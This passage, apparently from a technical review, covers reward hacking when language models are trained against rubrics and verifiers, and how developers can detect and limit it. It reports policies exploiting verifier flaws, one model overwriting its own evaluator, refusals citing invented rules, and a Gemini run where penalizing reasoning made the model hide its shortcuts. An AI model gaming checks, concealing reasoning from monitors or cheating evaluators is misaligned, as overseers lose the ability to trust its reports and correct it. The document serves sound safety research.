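The paper trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training reward. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that training didn't use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote 10,900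 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

This incentive was visible before training. In 300 of the untrained model's answers, adding a mention of a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Developers could test these two edits when auditing any rubric.

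The paper then combined the criteria in other ways. In its own method, ProRubric, a model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, then rewrites each group as one description. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets the whole description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

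| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

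The figures after training are averages of three runs. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain why it fell. Changing how the criteria combine recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss.

The rest of the loss is harder to attribute to adding up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the policy still trades one group of criteria against another because ProRubric sums the groups' points. But appropriateness was the same in a run with only one group, where there were no group scores to sum. That run had a weaker learning signal, since in about two-thirds of its groups of answers, every answer received the same reward. Even so, the result suggests that much of the remaining loss comes from what the criteria reward, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue.

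Fine-tuning the same model on example answers released with the rubrics, without reinforcement learning, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. But it lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric did not reduce accuracy. This simpler method is still worth trying first for a developer who has good example answers.

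### Preferences that no criterion mentions

A verifier can also give higher scores for features that are not in the rubric. Wang and colleagues planted such a preference by adding 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score, which ran from 0 to 1, whenever an answer had the chosen feature. In the chest-pain example, that bonus would be worth 7 of the 14 points. They used IFBench, a test of instruction following, to evaluate the policies trained on general instructions, and HealthBench to evaluate those trained on medical questions.

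| Planted preference | General instructions: exploitation began | IFBench score | Medical questions: exploitation began | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | Never | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| A fixed layout | Step 301 | 27.3 | Never | – |

"Never" means at no point during the run. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Self-praise was the last exploit to appear on both datasets and did the most damage.

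The fixed layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, while the other exploits spread by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly because the policy was less able to produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting policy, Qwen3-4B, directly for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

Reducing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. On medical questions, the policy began to exploit the preferred words at step 133 instead of step 91. Clearer wording of the ordinary criteria wouldn't have helped, because the bonus didn't depend on them.

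### Splitting criteria and asking for evidence

Splitting compound criteria should reduce the most common verifier mistake. If naming a heart attack and explaining the signs each carry a weight of 1.5, an answer that does only the first scores 10.5/14, or 0.75, instead of the mistaken 0.86. Mahmoud and colleagues reported error counts that support this change, but they didn't train a policy with split criteria.

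Splitting a criterion also gives a policy more small criteria to satisfy instead of the important ones. It is safer to have the verifier judge the two parts separately and a program award the 3 points only if both pass. ProRubric instead asks for one verdict on a whole group, which makes each group a compound criterion, and verifiers often credit those too generously. Requiring every part to pass also denies points to more good answers, as requiring every grader to agree does. If the verifier wrongly fails each part 5% of the time, independently, a good answer loses the points for a five-part criterion 23% of the time.

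The verifier could quote the sentence that meets the criterion, and a program could check that the sentence appears in the answer. This could help when verifiers credit content that the answer never states. It would do less against topic matching, since an answer on the right topic usually contains something to quote. It could also reject good answers that make a point across several sentences. Mahmoud and colleagues required their verifiers to explain every verdict, which evidently wasn't enough, but they didn't test quotations.

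Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested a related idea on questions about images. When a criterion concerns a value such as a time or a position, a language model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program then compares the two. A language model judges the other criteria from text alone, so it can't work out the answer from the image and credit a response that never gave it.

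This design was tested on 1,000 deliberately bad answers of four kinds. The table shows false acceptance for three of the kinds. The fourth kind was irrelevant answers, and every version rejected about 98% of those.

| Version | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
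| No checking program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers stayed at about 95% in every version, so the protection didn't come from rejecting more good answers. But the full design still accepted nearly a fifth of the answers written to fool it. Also, a program can't check an explanation the way it checks a time.

### Penalties and vetoes

Penalties for false claims and padding would address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but the team left testing this to future work. The penalties would need enough weight to have an effect. The team's rubrics already included criteria that forbade particular content, but these carried 5% of the total weight, and the share of them that answers satisfied fell from 59.4% to 53.0% during training.

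ProRubric's failure clauses provide some direct evidence. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. After training, appropriateness scores were 36.8 with the failure clauses and 34.5 without them, but the runs varied enough that this difference could be due to chance.

Heavy penalties can also make a policy too cautious, because a blank answer avoids them all. Under the chest-pain rubric, a blank answer already scores 4/14, and it would score half the maximum if the penalties had a total weight of 10. A length penalty carries a similar risk and, judging by the test with half the length limit, wouldn't restore a missing recommendation.

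Vetoes deal with missing essentials more directly. Yu and colleagues label each criterion essential or additional. If an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them, its reward is zero. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum. If advice to call an ambulance is essential, the answer that does everything except give that advice drops from 0.64 to zero, while the answer that gives only that advice keeps 0.64.

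Training with their full method gave higher average accuracy on 15 image benchmarks than rewarding the final answer alone: 77.7% against 76.4% with one training set, 78.1% against 76.4% with another, and 78.2% against 77.4% with a third. Because the rubrics, the extraction, the scaling of scores and the veto all changed together, these comparisons don't show what the veto contributed. The grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are better evidence for making points depend on one another, but they cancel only the points of one group, not the whole reward.

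A veto makes false rejection more harmful, because one wrong rejection cancels the whole reward. If every answer sampled for a prompt misses an essential criterion, all the rewards are zero and don't show which answer came closest. Developers should reserve vetoes for the one or two omissions that would make an answer unacceptable, and measure false rejection on those criteria separately. Softer scoring may be enough for the rest. When ProRubric gave partial credit for each group, appropriateness was 36.3, almost the same as with all-or-nothing credit.

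### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same targets at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. They graded all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. The method needs no extra verdicts.

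One study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the trusted check. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter policy's trusted score on science questions peaked near step 200, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria ignored, it fell 16.4 points. Ignoring half the criteria also raised the average trusted score over the last 200 steps from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine from ignoring half the criteria.

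The best score during training hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the later decline. It works less well when several criteria measure nearly the same thing. If each of two near-copies has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that leaving out similar criteria together improved the trusted score further.

Random omission can't penalise a fault that nobody has written down, so someone has to add criteria as new exploits appear. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that writes new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers, but didn't test this themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's defects before training starts, a step that could be combined with either approach.

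### The chest-pain rubric, revised

A revised rubric could combine several of these changes. The weights are illustrative, and none of the experiments above trained a policy on this exact combination.

| Criterion | Weight | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person, near the start, to call an ambulance now | 5 | Zero reward for the whole answer if missing |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause; explains what points to it | 3 | Two verdicts, with points only if both pass |
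| Says what to tell the ambulance crew | 2 | The verifier quotes the sentence |
| Penalty: suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | 4 | The verifier quotes the sentence |
| Penalty: makes a false medical claim | 4 | The verifier quotes the claim |
| Penalty: adds advice that has no bearing on the emergency | 2 | The verifier quotes the advice |

For example, a short answer might only tell the person to call an ambulance, while a long one meets every desired criterion but adds irrelevant advice and a false claim. Under the original rubric, the short answer scores 0.64 and the long one gets a perfect score. Under the revised rubric, the short answer scores 15/20, and the long one scores 14/20 if the verifier detects the false claim but 18/20 if it misses it.

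## Checking the reward while training runs

A revised rubric or a retrained verifier can still have weaknesses that appear only once a policy trains against it. The training reward doesn't reveal them, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the verifier. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward peaked at the last checkpoint or one evaluation earlier, even where the panel's scores peaked midway through the run. To distinguish improvement from exploitation, developers need a second measurement that doesn't influence the reward.

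### Scoring a fixed sample

Before training, the developer reserves a fixed set of questions, including hard ones, that the policy never trains on. At every checkpoint, the policy answers each question once, with the same sampling settings as in training. The training verifier and a more trusted check then score the same answers. The developer plots the verifier's average score (the training reward) and the trusted check's average score (the oracle reward).

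Egashira and colleagues scored the 256 answers that each training step already produced, so they didn't need to generate extra ones. This gives a fair estimate only if no question comes up twice, which was true of their runs. The questions also change from step to step, so the curve moves a little even when the policy stays the same.

The trusted check can be people, a program or a stronger model from another developer. Policies can fool any of these, as the refusals citing invented rules fooled an oracle, so someone should also read about twenty randomly chosen accepted answers at each checkpoint. If 20% of accepted answers use an exploit, a sample of twenty will include at least one of them 99% of the time. If only 5% do, the chance falls to 64%.

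A steady gap between the two curves isn't always reassuring. If the policy is right on a share $x$ of the questions, the gap is

$$a(1-x) - bx$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, the gap is 8.5 points when the policy is right 10% of the time, and it should shrink to 2.5 points by the time the policy is right half the time. If it is still 8.5 points then, and $b$ hasn't changed, the false acceptance rate has risen to 22%. Developers should therefore plot both error rates as well as the gap.

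Keeping the questions fixed also lets researchers compare results question by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained to agree with their own majority answers. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### How many answers the comparison needs

Let $u$ be the share of all sampled answers that the verifier wrongly accepts, and $v$ the share that it wrongly rejects. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gap is $g = u - v$, and its standard error over $n$ answers to different questions is

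$$\sqrt{\frac{u + v - g^2}{n}}$$

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for a run in which wrong acceptances rise from 6% to 12% of answers while wrong rejections stay at 4%.

| Quantity | Measured value | Interval with 300 answers | Interval with 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap early in the run | 2 points | −1.6 to 5.6 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| Gap later in the run | 8 points | 3.6 to 12.4 | 5.6 to 10.4 |
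| Growth of the gap | 6 points | 0.3 to 11.7 | 2.9 to 9.1 |

A sample of 300 answers is enough to notice an exploit that is spreading to most of the policy's answers, but detecting a gap of two or three percentage points between the two checks' acceptance rates takes 1,000 or more. Both checks need to score the same answers. If each scored its own sample and accepted about half of it, the margin of error on the gap would be 8 points with 300 answers per sample and more than 4 with 1,000.

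Several answers to the same question provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. One rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same question. At that correlation, 1,000 answers to 125 questions would provide about as much information as 212 independent answers.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms, since about one in 20 checkpoints will fall outside its 95% interval by chance. Lyu and colleagues' rule of requiring a rise at two evaluations in a row also works well here.

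### Cheaper warning signs

Some warning signs are very easy to record. A sudden drop in answer length is the most useful, because many collapses under learned verifiers ended in empty or nearly empty answers. But it catches only that kind of exploit, and policies trained on rubrics exploited them with longer answers. It can also be a false alarm, since answers get shorter when the policy produces less filler.

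A very small divergence from the starting model is reassuring, but a larger one is weak evidence about whether the policy has learned to exploit the verifier. If $K$ is the KL divergence of the policy's answers from the starting model's, the share of answers that exploit the verifier can have changed by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points. At 2, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out, and useful learning can also produce a divergence that large.

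A growing gradient can also be a sign that the policy is exploiting the verifier. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. When the policy began to fill its responses with extra brackets and new HTML tags, the gradient grew and true accuracy fell.

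Gradients also jump in healthy training. In a summarisation experiment by the same team, they spiked at the start of each training round, when the reward was rising fastest. Gradients can also shrink once an exploit dominates the responses, because groups of responses with equal rewards produce no update.

Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, which measures how varied the policy's word choices are, as a sign that training is going well. They report mixed results for language models that look for exploits. One detector for coding agents improved its macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts at once, but it scored between 0 and 0.4 on exploits that depended on the meaning of the code. An auditing agent that worked without seeing the judge did much better, flagging all six exploited runs in the planted-preference experiments by Wang and colleagues.

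### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a more elaborate sign for training with rubrics, which needs no second grader. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The self-internalisation gap is

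$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big]$$

where $\ell(o)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $o$. If the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with the rubric in front of it.

In each of the four runs, this gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifiers, the gap narrowed until partway through training, then levelled off or widened again. With the strong ones, it kept narrowing to the end. The gap was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed the same pattern, and a separate test ruled out answer length as the explanation.

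The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that climb and then flatten will correlate strongly. The position of the peak is better evidence, but 100 steps is a wide margin in runs of several hundred steps, and each setting was run only once.

The method also does not test the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing, so a developer who watched only the gap would have let the run continue. But when the panel judged without rubrics, it usually ranked the trained policy's answers below the untrained model's.

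### What training records cannot settle

All these signs depend on assumptions about what right answers look like. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this is unavoidable for a fixed verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts and accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. Even if the training record includes every question, answer, verdict, probability and gradient, as well as the policy's parameters, it contains no information about correctness except the verdicts.

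Suppose the verifier accepts both 12 and 15 as answers to a question, but only one is right. The verifier gives the same verdicts whichever one it is. With the same random choices, the policy therefore gets the same updates, writes the same next answers and leaves the same record in either case, so the record cannot show which answer is right.

- An alarm based only on the record goes off as often when every accepted answer is right as when some are wrong, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.
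- Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't be sure which. For any accepted answer, there is a possible world in which a given method mislabels it at least half the time.
- No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer right answers, because swapping the worlds swaps the two groups.

These results assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer, but they also hold without that assumption. Dropping it only adds possible worlds, and the indistinguishable ones are still among them.

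The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every conceivable pattern of right and wrong answers, so monitors may still work in practice. Anyone can see that "{" is not the answer to an arithmetic question, but they know this from arithmetic, not from the verdicts. A drop in length is a useful warning because people know that an empty answer can't be right. The self-internalisation gap relies on the text of the rubric and on the assumption that a policy writes better answers when shown it. Large gradients point to exploitation only if true quality changes gradually between similar answers.

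Outside information can also come from checking some accepted answers directly, which Moya and colleagues call an audit. Auditing an answer rules out every world in which its label would be different, so the fixed sample should get most of the monitoring budget. Between checkpoints, the more easily measured signs can help decide when to run it early.

### When the gap starts to grow

A developer who finds a growing gap should first read the answers that the verifier accepted and the trusted check rejected. If these answers share a trick, developers usually return to a checkpoint from before the gap widened, repair the verifier, repeat the audit and resume training. Continuing from the latest checkpoint is riskier because that policy already uses the exploit often and will immediately earn rewards from any remaining weakness.

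Speed matters because an exploit can feed its own growth. In the simplest example that Moya and colleagues give, a question has one right answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. The logarithm of the ratio $p_H/p_G$ then changes at the rate

$$p_N\,(p_H - p_G)$$

so the exploit gains on the right answer only if it is already the more common of the two. Real policies have no such clean threshold. In a larger simulation, true accuracy kept improving when a tenth of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when the share was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

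Stopping training early is the easiest response. It preserves what the policy has learned but prevents further improvement. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest oracle reward and then scores it again on fresh questions, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If ten equally good checkpoints were each scored on 300 answers, with accuracy near 50% and independent errors, the top scorer would look about 4 percentage points better than it is.

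### Keeping the policy close, and keeping gradients small

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues show that in idealised training the divergence can't exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the share of answers the verifier accepts at the start and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If the verifier accepts 20% at first, a weight of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 80. To guarantee that exploits gain no more than 10 percentage points, the divergence must stay below 0.02. This requires a weight of 40, which would limit gains in correct answers just as tightly.

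Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise large gradients. Their objective is

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average training reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a tiny change to the policy would lose much of the reward. They argue that exploits often sit on such peaks, since a wrong answer may pass only with one odd arrangement of brackets, while a right answer should still pass when reworded. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

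| Training reward | Penalty | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Learned verifier | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Learned verifier | KL divergence | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Learned verifier | Gradient size | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rules | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rules | Gradient size | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty clearly beat the KL penalty here. It also added little time in another experiment, where it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. But a rule-based reward with no penalty beat the gradient penalty by 11 and 5 points, so the penalty is not a substitute for a better verifier.

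Ackermann and colleagues also tried periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy, which they found shrinks gradients indirectly. On summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but barely changed that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family (82.5% and 82.0%).

The approach is weak against exploits that aren't on a sharp peak. A verifier that accepts everything produces no gradient, and so no penalty, however bad the answers are. The planted error that accepted any answer containing "python" might be similar, because the rest of the answer could change freely without losing the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that in such cases their penalty could favour the exploit and monitoring the gradient could be misleading, though they saw neither happen. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, exploits became more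 common both with and without a gradient penalty.

### Putting trusted verdicts into the reward

Egashira and colleagues took the reward from the trusted check on some steps and from the faulty verifier on the rest. When they used the trusted check on every tenth step, runs that would have reached a plateau were mostly just delayed. Runs heading for collapse still collapsed, only a little more slowly, and preventing that required the trusted check on every second step. In a 500-step run with 256 answers per step, checking every tenth step requires 12,800 trusted verdicts, and checking every second step requires 64,000.

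In most of these runs, the policy kept the exploit and learned to combine it with correct working, and the faulty verifier ended up accepting nearly every answer. From then on, the policy learned nothing from the training steps scored by that verifier and improved only through those scored by the trusted check. If a developer later dropped the trusted check, the policy would already be triggering the verifier's error in almost every answer.

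Moya and colleagues use trusted verdicts more selectively. Their method audits randomly chosen accepted answers and lowers the probability of those it finds to be wrong. It first removes any part of this correction that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows, so the probability taken from exploits goes to right answers. If the method audits a quarter of the accepted answers, it counts each error four times to account for errors in the answers it didn't audit.

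One test of the correction used a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% were right when a quarter were audited.

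This result is striking, but it comes from a very small model with a single obvious exploit and audits that were always correct. The method could also require too many audits for people to do, though a stronger model could do them. With 512 answers per step, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, and half of them accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would take 64,000 verdicts over 1,000 steps.

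### When a detector becomes part of the reward

A developer with a good exploit detector may be tempted to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it flags an exploit. A model's written reasoning is an obvious place to look for exploits. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that GPT-4o was much better at catching reward hacking by coding agents when it could read their reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs.

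Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

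Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only about 10%. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

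To see why this happens, suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 30% of the time, a shortcut always passes the verifier, and an alarm cancels the reward.

| Behaviour | Chance of an alarm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0% | 0.30 |
| Shortcut discussed in the reasoning | 90% | 0.10 |
| Shortcut taken silently | 20% | 0.80 |

If 90% of shortcuts are open at first, the detector catches 83% of all shortcuts. Training then favours silent shortcuts, and once all shortcuts are silent, the same detector catches 20%. A penalty five times as large would remove the advantage of the silent shortcut too, until the policy found a version that the detector catches even less often.

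Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when agents lose reward for safety violations a monitor detects, more training can make them better at evading the monitor. A better monitor only makes evasion harder. Baum adds that training can favour self-serving reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward therefore protects it less than Google's comparison might suggest.

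Penalties based on a detector can still reduce cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite its own evaluator and did so in 99.9% of attempts. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations that tracked this behaviour, and reduced the advantage of answers that scored high on it. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of coding problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. A separate check is needed to establish whether the same direction still identifies the remaining cheating.

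It is safer to stop training and repair the verifier when an alarm goes off, and to keep at least one check out of the reward for the whole run. Using that check to choose among 20 checkpoints still creates some selection pressure, but far less than training on it for hundreds of updates would.

### What a training report should state

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because studies rarely describe their verifiers well enough for anyone to reproduce the verifiers' errors. The table lists the protocol's main items, with evidence from their survey for each.

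| Subject | What to state | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, settings and method of extracting answers; separately, the grader used for the final evaluation | Two settings of one maths library disagreed on half of the same answers |
| Errors | Both error rates, or $J$ with its margin of error, on the policy's own answers at the start and end; results on worthless answers; the share of invalid verdicts | One verifier without references rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one |
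| Training | Oracle reward beside training reward; best and final checkpoints; variation between runs; success in several attempts as well as in one | The best checkpoint alone can hide a later collapse |
| Baselines | Results with random rewards, and with more than one family of models | Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, against 29.1 with correct ones |
| Test questions | Whether they are newer than the model, and a test for memorisation | Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the same model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B |
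| Training data | How the developer checked the reference answers and any demonstrations | After fine-tuning on demonstrations of which 1.2% contained cheating, two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning |

A report should also give the number of answers behind each score from the trusted check, and state whether that check ever influenced the reward or the choice of checkpoint. Publishing the sampled answers with the verdicts of both the learned verifier and the trusted check would let others rescore them with a better check. This matters most for essays and advice, where the trusted check may also have accepted bad answers.
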